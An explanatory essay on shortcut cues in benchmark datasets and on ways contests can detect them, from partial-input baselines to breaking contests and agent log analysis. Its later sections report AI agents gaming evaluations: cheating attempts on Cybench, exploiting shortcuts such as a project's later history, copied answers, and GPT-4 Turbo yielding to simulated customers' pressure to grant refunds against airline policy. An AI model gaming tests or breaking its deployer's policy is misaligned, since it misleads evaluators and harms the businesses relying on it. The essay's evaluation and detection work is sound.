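Anyone who tests thousands of words will find some large z values by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore lowered their significance threshold to account for the 28,000 different words in SNLI, so z has to exceed about 5, and the value for "no" is far above that.

A common word needs only a slight imbalance to exceed the limit. With three labels, a word that occurs 50 times has to appear with one label about 66 per cent of the time, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36 per cent. Large datasets therefore show more artifacts. Gardner and colleagues explain why collecting more data doesn't help, using a simple model with two labels. Suppose writers discard a share r of the examples in which a word would appear with the "wrong" label. Among those they keep, the word appears with the other label in a share

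½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.2, this figure is 56 per cent, no matter how many examples the same writers produce. The imbalance would typically exceed the limit of 5 after about 2,000 occurrences.

This test would have caught "not" in the argument data, but only in the training set. From Niven and Kao's figures, z is about 8.5 there, 2.8 in the development set and 0.7 in the test set. The same calculation works on tables. In the 2008 KDD Cup, 36 per cent of patients with ID numbers below 20,000 had cancer, compared with 7 per cent overall, which gives a z of about 18. The INFORMS contest organizers could have found the suspicious blanks by counting them, but only after deleting the pneumonia codes. Such checks should use the finished files, because the last round of cleaning may create a cue.

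Counting takes very little computing, but it covers only the features someone has listed. Huang and Zhu automated the search for words, negation, sentiment, tense, names, spelling mistakes and words shared between the two parts of each example, and applied it to ten datasets, including SNLI and the Story Cloze Test. Their method gave a misleading result on SWAG, a set of multiple-choice questions about what happens next, because SWAG had so many weak cues that its five strongest looked unremarkable. A partial-input baseline, tested on SWAG's endings alone, scored 58 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing. Counts and partial-input baselines therefore work best together.

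A large z also doesn't mean a cue is useful. Sharma and colleagues found that right endings in the original Story Cloze data were more positive in tone than wrong ones, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵³. Yet a classifier that used tone, length and grammatical complexity scored only 50.3 per cent, while one that used short sequences of words scored 69.7 per cent.

### Is every simple correlation a fault?

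Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the strict standard rejects words that ought to predict the answer. Suppose reviewers in some collection like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with favorable reviews. Reviewers elsewhere may dislike pizza, but they would probably still use "amazing" as praise. The review "the pizza was amazing" stays favorable if "pizza" is replaced with "movie", but not if "amazing" is replaced with "greasy".

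The standard is also almost impossible to meet. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, a favorable sentence either affirms something good or denies something bad. For every word to be uninformative, exactly half the favorable sentences and half the unfavorable ones would have to contain a negation. Real writers don't balance their negations this way, and the imbalance isn't bias in any ordinary sense. Eisenstein concludes that somebody who knows the task has to decide which correlations are harmful.

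Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting real reviews should use the word "amazing", but they argue that a test of whether a machine understands language has to control for it. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the organizers say they are testing.

For each word on the list, organizers can ask whether changing that word alone could change the right answer. This separates "pizza", which doesn't affect the answer, from "amazing", which can. But it doesn't show whether negation words are a flaw in the data, because adding "no" to a hypothesis often changes the right answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like negation, which do affect the label, are the more common kind in language tasks. For these features, a partial-input baseline is more helpful because it shows whether a system could choose the label without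 reading the premise.

### Removing and adding examples

Once organizers have found a cue, they can delete examples that contain it. Brown and colleagues wrote filters that removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, mostly ones with easily guessed answers. After the filtering, the score of a model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them, so the benefit of seeing the video grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. When they deleted the same number of questions at random, the benefit stayed at 12.4, which shows that the choice of questions made the difference.

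The filters removed more than half the benchmark and changed the mix of questions. They deleted 86 per cent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2 per cent of the easy ones. Deleting examples can also create new cues. Brown and colleagues recommend repeating their check on the remaining questions, but had not done so.

Adding examples avoids this loss but requires care. Gardner and colleagues examined two datasets, one of questions and one of film reviews, that people had edited slightly. Edits to the questions changed the answer a little under half the time, and most of the word cues disappeared. Every edit to the reviews reversed the verdict, and the cues were as strong as before. We'd expect this if the editors replaced "awful" with "amazing", since both words would keep their usual labels.

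Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this approach can't succeed in the long run, because when organizers filter out examples that current models solve easily, larger models solve the filtered data within a year or two. Scores rose from 59 to 86 per cent on SWAG and from 47 to 93 per cent on its successor, HellaSwag. These gains don't show that the newer models used cues, because better models should also score higher for legitimate reasons.

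Their logical argument is stronger. Suppose a training set has four examples: "very good" (favorable), "very bad" (unfavorable), "not good" (unfavorable) and "not bad" (favorable). Every word appears once with each label, so the data passes the test for single words. A model can still memorize the four pairs without learning what "not" does, and it will then call "not very good" favorable. To prevent this, organizers would have to balance pairs of words as well, then groups of three, and so on. But balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would eliminate the task, because nothing in the text would predict the label.

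Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful point between too little balancing and too much. The mirrored arguments suggest there is, at least for tasks with separate parts. Mirroring balances every word and combination of words within the warrants, yet the whole argument still determines the answer. Cues that link the warrants to the claim could survive, as in the code-word example, but when Huang and Zhu searched the mirrored data, they found only one very weak cue, shared words.

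They also argue that balancing is undesirable because a model should learn sensible defaults, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift. This is a good reason to keep such patterns in training data, but it matters less for a contest's test set, which only has to measure a skill.

### Preventing cues during collection

Organizers can also change how people write the examples. Bowman and colleagues had professional annotators write hypotheses in several ways and collected 8,500 examples with each. They then tested how well a model given only the hypotheses could label new examples from each collection. Guessing would score about 33 per cent.

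| How annotators worked | Hypothesis-only score |
|---|---|
| Wrote from scratch about one sentence | 57.9% |
| Wrote from scratch about a paragraph | 48.3% |
| Edited a similar sentence | 45.1% |
| Edited a copy of the premise | 40.4% |

All four methods took three to four minutes per prompt, so the improvement required no extra time. The edited premises were somewhat less useful as training data, though this doesn't matter for a test set. Models that first trained on them averaged 69.6 on a set of other language tasks, compared with 72.2 for those that first trained on sentences written from scratch.

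Editing helped much less with the Story Cloze Test, where it reduced the score from endings alone by only about one point. This is probably because workers edited only the wrong endings, while the right ones were the original last sentences. In Bowman and colleagues' study, by contrast, all three hypotheses started as copies of the same premise. The argument data had the same imbalance as the Story Cloze data, because workers edited one warrant of each pair to produce the other.

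Processing every example's file in the same way, whatever its label, would have taken little effort and removed both the rounding difference in the alien signals and the line breaks in the human abstracts. It wouldn't help if the examples differed before they reached the organizers, as the patients in the KDD Cup did. Organizers then need records of where each item came from and when, as Kaufman and colleagues recommend.

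### A second test set

A second test set, gathered by other people from other sources, can catch cues nobody has thought of, but new people and sources aren't enough if the instructions stay the same. Vania and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model on hypotheses that workers wrote about news articles. It scored 47.8 per cent on further examples of that kind and 51.5 on MultiNLI, where different workers wrote about different texts under much the same instructions. It scored only about 34 per cent on the automatically paired sentences. Apart from MultiNLI's, these test sets had fewer than 250 examples each, but the gap is too large to be luck. The writers' habits apparently came more from the task than from who they were or what they read.

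Organizers should therefore change the procedure too, then test the partial-input baseline trained on the main data on the second set. If it still beats guessing, the two sets share a cue. If it doesn't, a system that does much worse on the second set may have been relying on a cue found only in the main data, though the drop alone proves little because accuracy nearly always falls on new data.

The cost is modest for short texts. Vania and colleagues paid $0.40 for each hypothesis about a news article and $0.175 for each label on a ready-made pair. At those rates, 1,000 new examples with four extra labels each would cost about $1,100 in worker pay. New recordings or medical images would cost far more.

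In agent benchmarks, the flaw may lie in the test environment rather than in the examples. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an automated audit of ten popular benchmarks in May 2026 and found 219 flaws of eight recurring kinds. They also published a checklist of 30 questions for designers.

The table pairs checks on fixed datasets with the known cases. The entries are judgments about what each check would have done, except the one for real replays in ASVspoof 2019, which the organizers used.

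| Check | Would have exposed or prevented | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | Story Cloze endings, SNLI hypotheses, cues in the argument task's warrants | Shared words in automatically paired sentences |
| Counts of single cues | "Not" in the argument data, KDD Cup patient numbers, INFORMS blanks, line breaks in abstracts | Photographer's tag, and silence unless somebody thought to measure it |
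| Mirrored examples | All cues within the argument task's warrants | Cues that link a warrant to its claim |
| Same processing for every label | Rounding in the alien signals, line breaks, trimmed silence | Writers' habits, differences between groups of patients |
| Second test set made by another procedure | Poor results on real replays in ASVspoof 2019, formatting cues in machine-written text | Photographer's tag, if the fall on horses looked like the usual drop on new pictures |

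## Which checks on the winning systems would reveal flaws sooner?

Most of these checks on the data would have missed the photographer's tag. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car exposed the problem, but that test requires a working copy of the system, and contestants usually submit only their answers. A few organizers have asked for more than answers, starting with a contest in 2007.

### Justifications in the 2007 entailment contest

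Systems in that contest, the third Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge, decided whether one short text implied another, as systems later did on SNLI. In an optional task, they also had to explain every decision in terms an ordinary user would understand. *Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) reports that the organizers set no format or length for the explanations, to avoid ruling out good ideas.

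Six entries supplied justifications. The organizers picked 100 of the 800 test pairs, and six judges rated each justification from 1 to 5 for how understandable it was. If it got at least 3, they also rated its "correctness", which they took to mean how convincing it was. A missing correctness rating counted as zero.

| Entry | Correct answers | Understandable | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (justifications edited by hand) | 73.1% | 4.27 | 2.75 |
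| B | 71.3% | 4.11 | 2.00 |
| C | 59.1% | 2.66 | 1.23 |
| D | 56.9% | 3.15 | 1.54 |
| F | 47.1% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| H | 45.1% | 4.09 | 1.49 |

The justifications exposed bad reasoning. In one pair, the first text said that Muybridge had developed an invention he called the Zoopraxiscope, and the second said that he invented it. All six entries correctly answered that the first implied the second. Entry H's justification was that people manufacture whatever they develop, and that "manufacture" and "invent" mean roughly the same thing. Voorhees writes that systems reached right answers by faulty reasoning "uncomfortably often".

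But the ratings were too inconsistent to use for ranking. For the Muybridge pair, clarity scores for entry C's justification ranged from 1 to 4. Judges with mathematical training often preferred formal notation, which the other judges strongly disliked. Voorhees concluded that it was too early to score explanations, and that the task was too abstract because users don't want to be told why an inventor has invented something. The next year's contest apparently dropped the justifications, though it kept the option of answering "contradiction" that had been introduced with them, according to NIST's *TAC 2008 Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) Track*.

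The judges also marked systems down for showing their internal scores, which could help someone check whether a system was using a shortcut. This was reasonable because the judges were standing in for users, but it rewards readable explanations over faithful ones. An explanation can also be sincere and wrong, as von Osten's would have been if he had explained how Hans did his sums.

The 2009 contest instead required teams to run ablation tests on every major knowledge resource in their systems, according to *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*. A team would remove a dictionary of related words, for example, and run the system again. The change in accuracy showed how much the dictionary had contributed. ACL's *RTE5* lists this change for each test. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* mentions the same rule for the 2010 contest.

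Twenty-one teams took part in 2009 even though the experiment was compulsory, so such a requirement need not drive teams away. But these tests removed parts of the system, not parts of the input. Requiring teams to train and test a version without the first text of each pair would have involved similar work, and that check later revealed the flaw in SNLI.

### Evidence as part of the score

The 2018 FEVER contest avoided the problem of disagreeing judges by scoring systems on their evidence as well as their answers. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes how 23 teams checked claims against Wikipedia. Their systems labeled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, they also had to return the sentences that supported or refuted the claim, and a correct label with incomplete evidence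 received no points.

The rule made a large difference to some teams. One ranked seventh on label accuracy alone, with 57.3 per cent, but 22nd out of 24 once evidence counted, with 22.9 per cent. The rule also left a loophole, because an answer of "not enough information" needed no evidence. A system that always gave this answer would have scored 33.3 per cent, ahead of eight teams.

The winner, with 64.2 per cent, chose Wikipedia pages partly by how many people visited them. This worked because the dataset's creators had taken their claims from the most visited pages. The team described the method openly, and the organizers called it a clever use of a bias in the dataset. But requiring systems to give evidence only checks that they found the right sentences, which they can do using a cue that would fail on claims about obscure subjects.

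Checking evidence is also laborious. The original annotators had missed some valid evidence sentences, so volunteers rechecked claims after the contest. They found that 90 of the first 618 claims had the wrong label, although they had concentrated on claims that many systems got wrong.

### Build It Break It

Unlike any of these rules, a 2017 shared task called Build It Break It gave people a reason to look for flaws in somebody else's system. As Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, "builders" trained systems to tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones. "Breakers" studied the systems' answers on sample sentences, then took other sentences and wrote a slightly altered version of each, such as "I'm mad for this movie!" for "I love this movie!" A pair of sentences broke a system if it got one right and the other wrong.

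Breaker j's score was

score(j) = (1/N) Σ_i a_i · (b_ij / n_j)

where N is the number of systems, a_i is system i's accuracy on ordinary sentences, n_j is the number of pairs the breaker wrote and b_ij is how many of them broke system i. Breaking a good system therefore earned more than breaking a bad one.

The pairs broke each of the six systems 24 to 29 per cent of the time. Changing "a little too willing" to "just willing enough" turned a criticism into mild praise and broke all six. Changing "emotional power" to "emotional pain" broke only the two systems that relied on counts of words and short phrases, which is what we'd expect if they treated "pain" as a cue. Successful pairs tended to break more than one system.

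A system that got both sentences in a pair wrong did not count as broken. As a result, the systems with the worst and best overall scores looked about equally sturdy, with the pairs breaking them 26 and 25 per cent of the time respectively. The contest also didn't trace any failure to an artifact in the training data. A breaker can show that a system fails on a phrase, but the system might fail because the phrase is difficult, not because of an artifact.

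Only two outside contributors built systems for film reviews, so the organizers added three themselves. A parallel task on answering questions about a sentence attracted no outside builders and one team of breakers. Ettinger and colleagues blame the low turnout on the short timetable. They also suspect that people were reluctant to submit work for others to break, so they suggest letting builders enter anonymously. They found, too, that breakers had given some sentences questionable labels.

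### Handing over a working system

Ettinger and colleagues had considered asking builders for their code but let them run their own systems. FEVER's second contest, in 2019, required builders to submit working systems as Docker images, packages that run on anyone's computer. The organizers put eight systems online, and breakers could try out 50 claims at a time, twice a day, before submitting up to 1,000. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports that the organizers checked the breakers' claims and reduced each breaker's score in proportion to the share that were faulty. For one team, 35 per cent of claims were faulty.

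| System | Score on ordinary claims | Score on breakers' claims |
|---|---|---|
| DOMLIN | 68.5% | 35.8% |
| CUNLP | 67.1% | 32.9% |
| UNC (2018 winner) | 64.2% | 30.5% |
| UCLMR | 62.5% | 35.8% |
| Athene | 61.6% | 25.4% |
| GPLSI | 58.1% | 19.6% |
| Papelo | 57.4% | 37.3% |
| Official baseline | 27.5% | 11.1% |

Papelo rose from seventh place to first. These falls don't prove that the systems used shortcuts, because many of the new claims were harder. Some required arithmetic with dates, and others combined facts from several Wikipedia pages. On nine paraphrased claims, the systems chose the right label 43 per cent of the time on average but never found the right evidence.

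In a third phase, teams could repair their systems, but only CUNLP did. Its score rose by 3.7 points on the breakers' claims and by 1.7 on the ordinary test. CUNLP had also been a breaker and based the repairs on its own attacks, so these gains are weak evidence that the repaired system would withstand attacks by others. Only three new builders and three breakers qualified in 2019, compared with 23 teams the year before. The extra work may have put people off, or fewer may have been interested in a second contest on the same data.

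Organizers could use the same arrangement for intervention tests like Pfungst's. Before awarding a prize, they would run the leading systems on copies of the test examples with a suspected cue added or removed. They could also include harmless alterations as a control. If they pasted a copyright tag onto 200 pictures of cars and a system never answered "horse", they could be about 95 per cent confident that the tag causes this error in less than 1.5 per cent of such pictures. For n altered examples with no changed answers, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

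Organizers can put altered examples in the test set from the start, but these can check only for cues the organizers already thought of. Storing the winning systems lets other people run new tests on them years later, as Rodrigues and colleagues did with the argument contest's winner.

Kaggle already has some of the infrastructure for such checks. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* describes its "code competitions", in which contestants submit a program and Kaggle runs it on test data they have never had, so that they can't study the data. Organizers could rerun the ten best programs on altered data with a little more computing and someone to prepare the alterations. Companies may refuse to hand over valuable models, but organizers could still send altered examples to a model over the internet. Requiring winners to pass intervention tests is still only a proposal.

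### The PetFinder winner

A sponsor who wants to use the winning system has another reason to examine it. In April 2019, PetFinder.my (2019), a Malaysian pet adoption site, announced the winners of its Kaggle contest on predicting adoption. About 2,000 teams had competed, and the site planned to use the winners' solutions. Kaggle later disqualified the first-placed team.

Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had come sixth, volunteered to help. Nine months after the contest, while working on the first-placed team's program, he found encoded test answers in it. Vice reports that the team had probably collected the answers from Kaggle or PetFinder.my, and had hidden the decoding behind many layers of code with ordinary-looking names such as "get_dict". Minixhofer calculated that without the answers the program would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th.

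Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1 and says that the program used a stolen answer for only one pet in ten. These figures are inconsistent. Correcting a tenth of the answers should remove about a tenth of the error, which would raise the score from 0.43 to about 0.49. If the team really scored 0.912, the leaderboard alone should have aroused suspicion. If it scored about 0.49, the cheating was much better hidden, and someone had to read the program to detect it.

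Reading the program worked because people had written the cheat into it. If a neural network had learned a shortcut, it would be spread across millions of numbers, with no suspicious function to find. The discovery also depended on one student, who told Vice that, as far as he knew, he was the only volunteer who had kept going. Many winning systems, including the Netflix Prize winner, never reach this stage.

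Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to require all solutions to be public. The rules already required an open-source license, but this didn't oblige anyone to publish the code.

### The case for reading agents' logs

For agents, reading the log can replace some of this work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that testers should examine logs routinely, and they set out four principles.

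First, testers should decide what they want to learn, because this determines which errors matter. Someone looking for agents that delete databases can easily dismiss false alarms but must not miss a real case. Second, the logs must contain everything needed to judge the behavior. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke the rules without seeing its instructions. Third, testers should write a precise rubric for any language model that reads the logs, then compare the model's judgments with people's on logs not used to write the rubric. Fourth, they should check how the behavior relates to success. If nearly all attempts to cheat occur in failed runs, as with the guessed answers on Cybench, those attempts have hardly inflated the scores.

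For the last principle, Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a simple ratio:

risk ratio = P(success | behavior) / P(success | no behavior)

A ratio of 2 means that runs with the behavior succeed twice as often. It doesn't show that the behavior caused the success, since better models might both succeed and behave that way more often.

They tried the method on the airline tasks of TAU-bench (also written τ-Bench), using logs from 13 models. The customers are simulated, and the agent has to follow the airline's policy. The score, called pass^5, is the probability that an agent will succeed in five independent attempts out of five. If agent runs task i n_i times and succeeds c_i times, its score over T tasks is

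pass^5 = (1/T) Σ_i C(c_i, 5) / C(n_i, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs out of n. This is a strict standard. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten on every task scores only 59 per cent.

The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which the better agents did relatively worse. They wrote a rubric, had two language models apply it to the logs, and checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had an official answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the models' average score from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

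The doubling is unsurprising given that agents must have scored only about 1.6 per cent on the flawed half to average 20.8 over both halves. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass would have had the same effect, whether or not the tasks were flawed. It therefore matters more that the tasks really were faulty, and the study has good support for this. A team at Amazon had already reviewed the same 50 tasks by hand, and the two groups agreed on 41. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that review only after finishing their own analysis.

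This part of the study could not have found shortcuts, because the rubric considered only runs marked as failures. Evidence that logs can expose shortcuts comes from other work, such as the searches by Kapoor and colleagues and by CAISI.

A second analysis did find a difference between models that did not show up in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy, for instance by giving an undeserved refund. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but an airline would want to know about a difference that large.

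### Can better benchmarks replace the logs?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that logs need to be read even when a benchmark is well built, because careful designers can't foresee every trick an agent will discover on a long task. This is convincing for shortcuts such as reading a project's later history. Their own case study gives more support to the objection that proper design would make reading logs unnecessary, since a careful reviewer could have noticed before release that an official answer broke the airline's policy. But the benchmark was released with faults like this one, and the logs showed where to look for them.

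Kirgis and colleagues argue that it matters how an agent succeeds, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a trick may stop working after a small change in the surroundings. This answers another objection, that a success counts however the agent achieved it. The patient numbers in the 2008 KDD Cup are a good example of such a trick.

The hardest objection to answer is that language models make mistakes when they read logs, so somebody must check the checkers. The study gives figures for this:

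| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | Also flagged by Amazon's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 of 25 | 22 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 of 25 | 24 of 24 |

The models missed very little but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. The rubric was also based partly on some of the tasks, so the comparison doesn't fully meet the paper's third principle. The agreement with Amazon's list is more reassuring, because those reviewers worked separately.

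Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behavior in a log is much easier than completing the task, so an unreliable agent can still be useful for reading logs. The figures support this if a person checks every flag. The model raised 35 flags for 50 tasks, so it saved people little reading, but it would save far more in a search for something rare among thousands of logs.

The paper argues, without giving prices, that analyzing logs costs less than running more tests, because the model reading a log goes through it only a few times, while an agent has to process its growing record at every step. It says log analysis hasn't become standard because doing it well takes time and money, and few people object when testers skip it. Several of its authors have an interest in wider adoption because they work for organizations that make log-analysis tools, including Transluce, whose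 tool Docent the study used.

To make skipping it harder, they propose that developers release logs with their benchmark scores, with restricted access where necessary. They also want a public register of each benchmark's known flaws. Such a register might have warned people who kept using the ASVspoof 2017 data after the silence cue became public.

### Who does the work, and who gains?

| Design | Who does the extra work | Main cost | Rewards finding a flaw? | Evidence so far |
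|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written justifications (2007) | Contestants, judges | 3,600 judgments of clarity for six entries | No | Exposed faulty reasoning, but judges disagreed |
| Compulsory ablation tests (2009, 2010) | Contestants | An extra run for each resource | No | Workable, but tests parts of the system, not cues |
| Evidence in the score (2018) | Contestants, annotators | Finding the valid evidence for every claim | No | Penalized unsupported answers, but the winner still used a bias in the data |
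| Breaking contests (2017, 2019) | Rival teams, organizers | Checking the attacks, hosting the systems | Yes | Found many weaknesses, but traced none to an artifact |
| Intervention tests on winners | Organizers | Computing, altered examples | Only if the rules say so | Researchers have exposed cues this way, but it is untried as a condition for winning |
| Putting the winner to use | Sponsor, volunteers | Months of work | No | Exposed one deliberate cheat |
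| Log analysis | Testers, language models | Model fees, human checking | No | Found copied answers, leaked examples and faulty tasks |

Intervention tests have the best evidence for revealing shortcuts inside a trained system, although all of that evidence comes from researchers who ran the tests after the contest. Log analysis has the best record of finding flaws in agents, and some institutes already use it before they publish results. Publishing every winner's code and keeping a register of flaws are still only proposals.

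Breaking contests are the only design in the table that lets people win by finding a flaw, yet they attracted very few teams. Their organizers suspected that builders disliked having their work attacked, but the rewards may also have been too small. The PetFinder.my contest drew some 2,000 teams with prizes totaling 100,000 ringgit. A simple way to test whether larger rewards would attract more teams would be to offer part of such a sum to anyone who shows that a leading system relies on a cue.
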